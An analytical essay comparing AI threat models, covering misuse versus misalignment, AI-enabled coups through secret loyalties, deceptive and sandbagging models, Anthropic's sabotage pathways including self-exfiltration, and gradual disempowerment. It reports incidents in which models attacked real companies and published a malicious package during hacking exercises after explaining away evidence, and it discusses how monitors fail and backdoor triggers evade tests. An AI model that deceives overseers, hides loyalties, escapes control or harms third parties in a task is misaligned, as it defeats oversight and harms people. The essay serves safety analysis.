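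This changes the ranking, and it matches the distinction Hendrycks and colleagues draw between bottom-up and top-down misuse. Ngo worries that people in AI safety will divide politically between those who fear small actors and those who fear large ones. A shared category might help prevent that, although it doesn't settle whether governments should allow the publication of model weights.

### When obedience makes misuse easier

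Ngo's argument relies on safeguards that help against both dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines measures that may reduce one danger but worsen the other. It considers a future AI system that is far better than people at all or nearly all intellectual work. If the system's goals differ from those its designers intended, it may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it does what its operators want, they can use it to dominate everyone else. They couldn't reliably do this with a system that ignored them, so progress on alignment may make misuse more dangerous.

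Critics dispute parts of this. Sharadin argues that an AI system would usually gain little more from extreme power than from moderate power, and that trying to get it would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks might be small for a system much more capable than people, and that a system whose goal has no limit in space or time can always use more resources. They present their argument about power-seeking as credible but not established. They also accept that some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, increase misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do.

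Suppose a training technique makes a model follow its operators more reliably, which reduces the harm from misalignment by 40% but increases the harm from misuse by 30%. The technique reduces the total expected harm if misuse initially accounts for less than about 57% of it, and increases the total if misuse accounts for more. An analyst who combined both dangers in one threat model and tested the technique only on misaligned systems would recommend it in every case.

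Which safeguards work depends largely on whom the model obeys. When Shah and colleagues train a model to refuse harmful requests, they make it follow the developer's rules over the user's wishes, which reduces misuse by customers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, containment and, above all, good governance to limit misuse of highly capable aligned systems. Governance matters most if the person giving the harmful orders runs the company that developed the model.

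### A coup from inside an AI project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think the likeliest culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they describe three things that would help them:

- **Loyal AI workers.** Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person.
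- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which could then pass it on to the systems it helps to design.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

In one fictional example, the head of a government AI project replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has these AI systems build a secret loyalty to himself into all later systems, including military robots. The robots eventually surround the White House.

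This story is hard to place in the four areas of risk that Shah and colleagues use, which they don't claim cover everything. They define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, but here the head of the project intends the harm. It isn't a mistake. It also isn't a structural risk in their sense, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. We could call it misuse by treating the project's official rules as the developer's intent. But their defence against misuse is to deny bad actors access, which is hard to do when a bad actor decides who gets access.

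Davidson and colleagues think a coup has much more in common with an AI takeover. They recommend many of the same safeguards against both, including checks for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. This supports Ngo's view that much of the technical work is shared.

The two dangers differ in who can run these safeguards. A company can monitor its own models for misalignment, and has good reason to. But a chief executive planning a coup could switch the monitoring off. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, and put some of their hope in those that no one can remove alone, such as government oversight. Government oversight doesn't help much if the head of state is the one planning the coup. One reader of their post warned that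 leaders might respond to the risk by installing allies to supervise AI companies.

A coup therefore needs its own threat model, even if engineers use some of the same tools to prevent coups and AI takeovers. Internal monitoring could be the best defense against a misaligned model but nearly useless against a person who controls the monitoring. Analysts should also consider coups by company leaders and by heads of state separately, because the right overseer in one case may be the person attempting the coup in the other.

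Davidson suggested that coups would deserve attention even if one were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. A reader of the post objected that preventing coups could make an AI takeover more likely, since a coup might prevent a takeover by ending the race between AI developers. If a coup destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, a coup that prevents a takeover does less expected harm whenever the chance of a takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

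One participant replied that this treats the risks of a coup and an AI takeover as unrelated. If AI systems help someone take over a country and then hand over the power, their alignment is probably working, so an AI takeover was probably unlikely. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in such cases was 3%. The coup would then destroy 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 3%. Another participant thought that handing over power was weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI might leave a human leader in place for as long as that was convenient.

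Davidson doesn't think work against coups typically makes an AI takeover more likely, but agrees that analysts should check each safeguard for this effect. Audits of a model's alignment could reduce both risks, for instance if a government insisted on them because it feared a coup.

### A list that became too short

Merging threats because they share a source of harm can easily go wrong, as a small example from 2025 and 2026 shows. A researcher who had followed AI safety for four years spent about ten minutes listing the threats that seemed most important: a capable misaligned AI agent, economic disruption, misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and a world war fought with AI tools. Nine months later, while preparing a lecture for master's students, the researcher reduced the list to three. The researcher merged war into misuse, because in both cases the danger comes from the humans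 behind the tools, and made economic disruption part of a gradual loss of human influence.

War and misuse share a source but few remedies. Customer checks and filters might stop a terrorist, but they won't stop an army that has its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI in warfare mainly under competition, where they recommend international agreements and human control over nuclear launches. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's railway example suggests that a war may not require malicious intent. Merging job loss with loss of influence is easier to defend, although money for people who lose their jobs wouldn't necessarily restore their influence.

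Three months after the lecture, the researcher tried again, sorting the threats by whether the danger came from humans or AI and whether one actor or many were responsible. This made it obvious that misuse by individuals and misuse by states or large companies are different problems, much as Ngo and Hendrycks and colleagues had argued.

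## Does it matter how an AI system comes to be misaligned?

A developer that has separated misalignment from misuse still has to decide how finely to divide misalignment. Researchers have divided it by what went wrong in training, by whether the system knowingly deceives people, and by how much the developer knows about the fault. The cause of misalignment seems to matter less for choosing safeguards than whether anyone can undo the harm.

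### Flawed training signals and misgeneralised goals

*Threat Model Literature Review*, by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts other people's threat models by two technical causes of misalignment. One is flawed training feedback, which the team calls "specification gaming". Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the team counts this feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. If human raters reward a model for playing down its mistakes, the feedback is flawed and the model learns to play them down more.

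The other cause is a misgeneralised goal, as in Shah's own threat model. The feedback may have been good, but the model skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended in situations unlike its training. A model that stops working in a new situation is not an example of this.

Kenton and colleagues also recorded how the fault leads to catastrophe in each threat model. In some, a misaligned system seeks power. In others, many systems that people depend on interact in ways nobody can easily stop. Five of the threat models combined both causes with power-seeking, and they thought these five would still hold if one of the causes were absent.

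The researchers then agreed on how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it caused one. Their scenario also combined the two causes. In it, developers build a very capable system without many more fundamental innovations. The system plans ahead, pursues a goal they didn't intend, and deceives them while it gains power.

In principle, better feedback corrects a flawed training signal, while more varied training makes a misgeneralised goal less likely. Cotra's threat model, which the team considered closest to its own, gives a reason to doubt that the difference between these causes matters for very capable systems. In it, a company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many tasks. Alex works out how its training operates and behaves well because people are judging it. It might want reward for its own sake or have some other goal that training happened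 to produce, but taking control from humans would help it in either case. Cotra didn't expect better feedback or more varied training to help much overall. She had more hope for measures such as examining a model's internals to select for good motives, which could work whatever the cause of the misalignment.

If Cotra is right, the ranking of interventions stays the same and an analyst can combine the two causes in one threat model. The case for separating them is stronger while people can still supervise a model properly. In Ngo's threat model, developers can detect bad goals and train them away as long as oversight is good enough, so it helps to know whether the raters or the narrow range of tasks led to those goals.

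It can be hard to tell which cause produced a failure, though. By the team's definition, one piece of bad feedback among millions makes a failure a case of specification gaming, even if that feedback made no difference. The team admits this is a drawback. One reader objected that no real training signal could be good in the required sense, because raters judge what they can observe and a bad outcome can look like a good one. If so, almost every failure would have a flawed signal somewhere in its training.

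### Is it enough to look for deception?

Another reader asked why the team's shared threat model included deliberate deception at all. Training on human approval already rewards answers that mislead people. If companies let such systems run large parts of the economy because it is profitable, a catastrophe could follow without any of the systems planning to seize power. The reader thought this story was more probable because it requires fewer assumptions.

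Rohin Shah replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone find a solution. Shah would add a detail to a threat model if it covers much of the probability and gives researchers a way to approach the problem. Shah guessed that catastrophes from misalignment were 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Deception also suggests an approach, because a system that knowingly deceives its designers must know something they don't. Researchers could concentrate on extracting that knowledge, which sounds much more manageable than specifying everything that humans value.

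One objection, which Shah also raised, is that other failures could still cause a catastrophe after people solve deception. Shah answered that these other catastrophes would be fairly unlikely once people had prevented the deceptive ones, and that evidence against this would be the main reason to reconsider.

At odds of 20 to 1, the branch without deception has a probability of about 5%. By the break-even formula, a researcher who can work on only one branch should choose deception unless wrongly neglecting the other branch would be more than 20 times as bad as wrongly neglecting deception. However, the odds were one person's guess, and a whole field can divide its effort between the branches.

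The two also disagreed about what deception would look like inside an AI system. The reader pointed out that people mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and expected training to produce AI systems that do something similar. Researchers who searched such a system for thoughts about deceiving humans might then find none. Shah found this plausible but still expected that researchers could notice the problem by analysing the system and extracting what it knew. By 2026, incidents that led Anthropic to change a risk rating had also provided some evidence on both points.

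### Anthropic's eight pathways

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed its sabotage threat model "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" but kept the eight pathways. They fall roughly into pairs:

| What the AI system does | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Undermines safety research | Holds back effort across much of the work; sabotages particular projects |
| Helps future misaligned models | Plants weaknesses in code; tampers with their training data |
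| Escapes control | Copies itself out of the company; keeps running inside it without permission |
| Interferes with other organisations | Undermines research at other AI developers; distorts decisions in major governments |

A 2025 pilot report listed nine pathways, according to METR, which reviewed it. Anthropic has since been able to revise the list without rebuilding the threat model, which is one of the main advantages of using pathways.

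Anthropic also divides misalignment by what it knows. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think that this form of it, at this magnitude, probably exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

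risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Type | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

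Anthropic's argument for safety depends on the type of misalignment. For misalignment it has already observed, it argues that the consequences are limited and that the models were mostly trying too hard to finish a task. Against pervasive misalignment, it argues that earlier models didn't have it and that tests would have found it. For context-dependent misalignment, it makes weaker versions of the same arguments and adds that current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps to a catastrophe.

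The best intervention changes too, at least between known and unknown misalignment. A developer has to find a fault before it can train the model out of it. Whether the fault is pervasive or context-dependent mostly affects how to search. If a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 situations, about 300 randomly chosen tests give a 95% chance of catching it. If it misbehaves in 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tests, and would probably do better to look for unusual situations to test than to run more of the usual tests.

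Mowshowitz doubts that this line is a good one. The model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain, and then even a very large number of ordinary tests would provide little reassurance. Mowshowitz thinks context-dependent misalignment might be even more dangerous than pervasive misalignment. That seems right for faults that appear only in these situations, and it is a reason to value monitoring in real use over more testing.

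Anthropic separately considers misalignment that someone causes deliberately, and rates the risk as low, partly because few people would have a motive. But the company leaders in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios would have such a motive, so the argument is weakest for the people with the most access to training.

### The assumption that all three types share

Nearly all of these arguments depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If the models lack this ability, finding no sign of serious misalignment is reassuring. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 10% before any tests. If the tests would reveal it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the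 chance is still about 7%.

According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made a similar argument in its April 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying that its tests would probably have detected any coherent misalignment. Redwood also thought that being wrong about this would not yet be critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This reason becomes weaker as models improve.

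Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false. The three types would then become more dangerous together, so rating them separately can make the total look better supported than it is. The possibility of strong covert capabilities is a better candidate for its own threat model than any of the three types. If a model had such capabilities, monitoring, on which the base case depends heavily, would work badly. Developers would need evidence that doesn't rely on the model's visible behaviour, and isolation and security for the weights would become more useful than another round of tests.

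### Can anyone undo the harm?

Anthropic also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. For most reversible threats inside the company, it argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and that many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors. It argues that the company would then notice at least one attempt and could limit the damage.

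The number of attempts is important. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. For an irreversible threat the first success may be enough, and the chance of catching a single attempt is still 30%. (Even the 97% assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it misses one attempt for a reason that applies to all of them, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one.)

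The irreversible threats that concern Anthropic most are a model copying itself out of the company and a model running persistently inside it without permission. Reviewing records the next day could be an adequate safeguard against a weakness in code, since an engineer can remove it before anyone uses it, but it is a poor safeguard against an escape. Anthropic describes both monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action, such as isolated environments, security for the weights and reviews of code changes. The blocking measures matter much more when nobody can reverse the harm, so whether a harm is reversible changes the ranking of interventions, whatever caused the misalignment.

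Mowshowitz isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems, and sees no reason to assume the damage would be small if one did.

Anthropic makes a separate argument for a model that quietly holds back effort on safety research. Each instance may look like ordinary mediocre work, so repeated attempts don't help the company catch it as much. Anthropic relies more on the claim that this would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Mowshowitz mostly agrees about current models, but thinks underperformance from something like a lack of motivation already exists and would be harder to catch than a deliberate plan.

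### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this threat model "very low but not negligible" in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on two newer models, Anthropic explained that the rating reflects its increased uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's individual claims as still adding up to "very low", and thinks it chose the higher rating out of caution.

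Anthropic's own incidents happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic disclosed these three incidents in July and later found a fourth, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

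In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and it also blamed two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Its explanation of the same events changed in about six weeks, which is a reason not to choose safeguards by cause alone. Isolating the exercises from the internet was the right response under either explanation, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents.

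Anthropic says the two behaviours were not a new kind of misalignment. It had reported milder forms of both before, and it found no sign that the models had worked together, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. It changed only its view of how severe the consequences could be, and a higher rating is a more natural way to record that than a new threat model.

But none of the eight pathways describes a model that harms strangers while trying to finish its assigned task. Mowshowitz complains that the threat model focuses on intentional harm, although much of what went wrong in OpenAI's Hugging Face episode was incidental, including damage to its training process. Nate Soares, another critic, pointed out that an AI system that isn't misaligned by Anthropic's definition could carelessly start other systems that turn out to be misaligned. Anthropic also hadn't found the danger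 in its tests before release, so noticing it required different evidence.

By the tests set out earlier, this supports adding a ninth pathway for reckless harm during an assigned task, with its own tests and a named safeguard. A separate threat model seems unnecessary, since isolation and live monitoring protect against both this kind of harm and an escape. The best argument against adding the pathway is that the damage was far below the catastrophic level that Anthropic's threat model covers. But the single rating doesn't show that the weak point was a hacking exercise rather than, say, safety research.

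Outside scrutiny of the rating has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and access to employees for a separate investigation of the incidents.

### Does one remedy work whatever the cause?

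Anthropic re-ran parts of the three main incidents with altered evidence, which makes them unusually useful for comparing remedies. The outward behaviour was much the same, an attack on somebody else's computers, but the models had got there differently:

| Model | What went wrong | What affected its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It explained away strong evidence that the systems were real | Clearer evidence made little difference until it was unambiguous |
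| Internal research model | It checked whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion | It stopped once it realised, but in most re-runs it carried on |
| Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real and assumed that the attack was allowed | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |

None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. Clearer instructions seem like an easy and fairly good fix for Opus 4.7's mistake, but they seem less promising for a model that can reason its way into dismissing the evidence in front of it.

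Safeguards that respond to a model's actions did better across the three incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the hacking filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that examined the models' written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place. Like the symptom-based procedures for reactor crews, the live monitors can work without a correct diagnosis.

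This bears on the argument between Shah and the reader who worried about self-deception. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. There was also weak evidence from the model's internals that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. So the reader was right that a system might not openly reason about deceiving anyone, and Shah had some reason to hope that researchers could still extract what it knew. However, the evidence about internals comes from a model that Anthropic already knew had misbehaved.

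Anthropic also found a partial remedy for the biased reasoning, though it looked for a single origin in training and didn't find one. The behaviour appeared in training records but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the model wasn't learning it directly from flawed training signals. More alignment training still reduced it on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models misbehaved only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

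The 80% figure shows how much the behaviour depends on context. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 records of exercises in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The behaviour was common once the company built a kind of hacking exercise it had never tested before, one that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

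Experiments by the AI researcher Owain Evans suggest that, for the same reason, a remedy can appear to work when it has not. Qureshi describes models that pass standard safety tests but still misbehave when the context contains a trigger, in one case a mention of the sea. A developer who relied on these tests alone could conclude that a new training method had fixed the model, when the misbehavior had only become dependent on context.

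Evans's group also taught one model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had tried the obvious remedy of filtering out references associated with owls. It isn't very natural to describe the second model's preference as the result of a flawed reward or a misgeneralised goal. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model, so a developer worried about inherited faults might get more protection from generating its training data with an unrelated model than from filtering the data.

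## Does it matter how fast the catastrophe comes and how many AI systems take part?

An AI catastrophe could take a week or thirty years, and it could involve one AI system or a million. Both quantities vary continuously, so an analyst would normally cover their full ranges in one threat model. A range may still need to be divided at a threshold, as when reactor engineers divide floods at the height where the water reaches a pump. For speed, the threshold is the point at which a response would take longer than the time left.

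### Which responses need time?

Let *T* be the time between the first warning that people take seriously and the point at which nobody can undo the harm. A response that takes a time *d* to put in place helps only if *d* is shorter than *T*. The lead times below are rough guesses, but the order is probably right:

| Response after a warning | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to a model or switch it off | Days |
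| Retrain a model or build a new monitor | Two months |
| Investigate an incident and change procedures across the industry | One year |
| Pass a law and enforce it | Three years |
| Negotiate an international agreement with inspections | Six years |

If *T* shrinks from 20 years to 10, every response still fits, and the analyst can fold the change into the existing threat model. If it shrinks from four years to two, a new law no longer arrives in time, and another response has to replace it. "Fast" and "slow" are therefore poor names for branches unless the analyst specifies the response. The difference between one month and three matters to a developer that relies on retraining but not to a parliament.

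Real lead times vary a lot. The warning about stuck valves still hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island after more than a year, while OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards in under a month.

Some plans depend on a long *T* without making this obvious. Convergence Analysis reviews several "theories of victory", or accounts of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. In one of them, "accident and regulation", which is modelled on nuclear power, a terrible but survivable accident causes a public outcry and governments then regulate AI strictly. This plan needs an accident of the right size and several years afterwards to put the regulation in place. If humanity cannot recover from the first serious accident, only measures already in place can help, such as security for the weights, isolated training environments and emergency powers that a legislature has granted.

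Planners can also move the boundary. A government that drafts an emergency law now may need only weeks to pass it later, and a developer that slows down makes *T* longer.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano doubts that developers could slow down once they needed to. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems ever faster. If a company paused during one, thieves might take the model or the methods for building it, and somebody else would carry on. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets.

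If he is right, an analyst could easily undervalue security. Suppose a pause would remove 40% of the expected loss, but only if nobody can steal the model. An analyst who rates the pause and security separately will give security no credit for that 40%.

### Are fast scenarios likely enough to plan for?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%, or "10-20%" over three years in the conversation itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, put it at more than 50%. Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if nobody slows down.

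Whether these differences matter depends on the break-even probability. If the probability of an explosion is 10%, a planner should prepare for one if being caught unprepared is more than 9 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes. At 20% the threshold is 4 times, and at 50% it is 1.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes (the numbers are invented). The first introduces security and isolation measures now and removes 30% of the expected loss, however fast progress is. The second collects incident reports and bases laws on them. It removes 50% of the expected loss if progress is gradual and none if there is an explosion. The expected loss is 100 with gradual progress and 200 with an explosion.

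| Programme | Loss removed, gradual progress | Loss removed, explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Security and isolation now | 30 | 60 |
| Incident reports and new laws | 50 | 0 |

The break-even probability is 20/80, or 25%. A minister who believes Erdil should choose the laws, and one who believes Kokotajlo should choose security. But if an explosion would cause a loss of 600, the break-even probability falls to 10%, and security is at least as good as the laws anywhere in Erdil's range. Severity matters here because it differs between the branches and so changes the loss from each mistake.

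Estimates for 2029 also give only a lower limit on the probability of the fast branch, because an explosion in 2035 would leave just as little time between warning and disaster, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The date still matters because preparations take time. A six-year negotiation that starts today won't finish before 2029, however slowly events unfold after that.

According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he expected. Both think the world needs a plan that makes sense at either probability, and that antagonising China is a mistake if a global treaty will be necessary. They differ on a pause. Erdil thinks it is too early for one, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. So the split seems to matter for a pause and much less for diplomacy. (Speed may not explain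 the whole disagreement, since the two also differ on how well powerful AI systems would treat people.)

Fast scenarios are likely enough to need their own threat model, at least for anyone choosing between measures that need a warning and measures that don't. Even the more sceptical forecaster gives these scenarios a probability that few planners would ignore if the risk were a fire or a flood.

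### One dominant system or many?

More AI systems can simply mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of ten independent systems has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If developers reduce each system's chance to 1%, the total falls below 10%. The best remedy is to make each system safer, as it would be with only one, so the analyst can treat the number of systems as a change in severity and doesn't need a separate threat model for it.

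The remedy changes when the harm comes from how AI systems interact. In 2021, Clarke and Martin sorted stories of AI takeover by variables such as speed and whether one system or several gain power. A well-known story with many systems is Critch and Russell's "production web", which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) quote in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies automate to act faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because it is quicker. Eventually they supply mainly one another and have no commercial reason to protect people. A regulator who shut one down would mostly send its customers to the others.

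Critch and Russell propose regulatory foresight and coordination. Chin also treats gradual loss of control as a harm that many agents cause together, and concludes that much of the work has to happen "downstream", in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Both approaches are quite different from Christiano's remedy, which is to secure a few companies before they go any further.

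The number of people or organisations that would have to act is a better dividing line than the number of AI systems, because it can change the kind of remedy needed. A million copies of one model may be closer to a single system, since one developer can retrain or withdraw them all. That developer can also decide alone to slow down, whereas two competitors need an agreement. Going from two competitors to five makes the agreement harder to reach but doesn't change the kind of remedy, so an analyst can treat it as a matter of degree.

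The speed of a catastrophe and the number of AI systems involved don't always go together either. In 2019, Christiano thought a sudden loss of control was unlikely and described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI gets better at whatever people can measure. But he also described "greedy" patterns in machine learning that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and then cause sudden breakdowns. An analyst who assumes that every scenario with many systems is slow would miss these breakdowns.

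### Harm that builds up before it breaks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, bases a threat model on that combination. In the "decisive" kind, an abrupt large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

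Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure. Surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is an existential threat by itself. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, nobody believes official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

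In this story, preventing the cyberattack might only postpone the collapse. Suppose any of ten kinds of shock could cause a weakened society to collapse, each with an independent 1% chance per year. The yearly chance of collapse is 9.6%. If engineers completely prevent one kind of shock, that chance falls only to 8.6%. If governments instead restore enough resilience for society to survive nine of the ten, it falls to 1%. In a healthy society that only a superintelligence could destroy, prevention is the better choice, because preventing that one event removes the whole risk and general resilience may do little against it.

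Kasirzadeh recommends combining two forms of governance, one for each kind of risk. She wants centralised control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response, similar to how governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, like financial regulators looking for risks to the whole banking system.

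The accumulative threat model has two weaknesses, both of which she discusses. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and points to Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that damage can spread, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since the world's economies kept functioning through the pandemic. The second weakness is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity an advantage because people can learn from it what to monitor, but she also says that researchers still need to find the thresholds and the methods. The threat model therefore requires different evidence, which nobody yet knows how to collect.

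### Why aligning each system may not be enough

The catastrophe need not involve a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system planning to take power.

They first explain why these institutions serve people tolerably well today. People influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions also depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have a reason to keep some of the population on their side. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than votes and boycotts, though it is harder to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue,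 which can be less attentive to its citizens.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need for people disappears. Competition is enough to cause this, even if nobody wants it. Imagine two equally large groups of companies, where every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In one group, AI systems make decisions alone and the companies grow by 10% a year. In the other, people approve every important decision and the companies grow by 5% a year. The first group has about 72% of their combined business after 20 years and about 91% after 50.

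This is why alignment in the usual sense may not help. A developer can test whether a system follows instructions, but every system could pass that test while the companies and governments using them drift away from what people want. A more obedient system may even be easier to put in charge. Shah and colleagues' two lines of defence against misalignment, better training and containment, do little about companies that use trustworthy systems to compete.

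Remedies can also interfere with each other. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the state now supports its citizens instead of depending on them, which shifts some power from them to the state. An analyst who studied only the economy would probably recommend the payments without noticing this effect.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work:

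- measuring how much influence people have lost, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI makes;
- limiting AI's influence through required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on what AI systems may own;
- strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democracy, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests;
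- research on how to align a whole civilisation of people and AI systems.

They acknowledge that limiting AI means giving up income, so companies have a reason to evade the limits and countries have a reason to hope that others will adopt them first. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

This threat model distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but no longer steer events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or energy. The two differ mostly in severity, except that the income payments help with hunger but not with influence, so it would be sensible to list them as separate pathways.

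### Wouldn't aligned AI systems warn people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power, but not an important separate risk. Even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and land, and AI can invest for them. If alignment works, the few dozen leaders of the top AI companies and the most important governments can each have a truthful, superhuman adviser. The advisers would warn these leaders if they were about to lose everything, and the leaders would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. The critic can imagine everyone losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

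One of the paper's authors replied that the two sides meant different things by "aligned". The author said the paper's argument holds if AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and fails only if alignment means something like carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. The author also expected an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or who spends it.

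The critic asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change their systems' goals. Another reader pointed out that Parliament's supporters beheaded one British king and others drove out another, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline. That is a fair point about how the decline began, but the tax example still shows that someone can formally hold power for centuries after losing the ability to use it.

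Good advice may also fail to produce good decisions. Climate scientists have warned governments for decades, and governments still do much less than the scientists recommend. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that companies and states coordinate better than individuals, so they could gain influence faster even if everyone had a loyal AI representative. It proposes a state whose institutions exist to preserve people's power, with personal AI as a useful extra.

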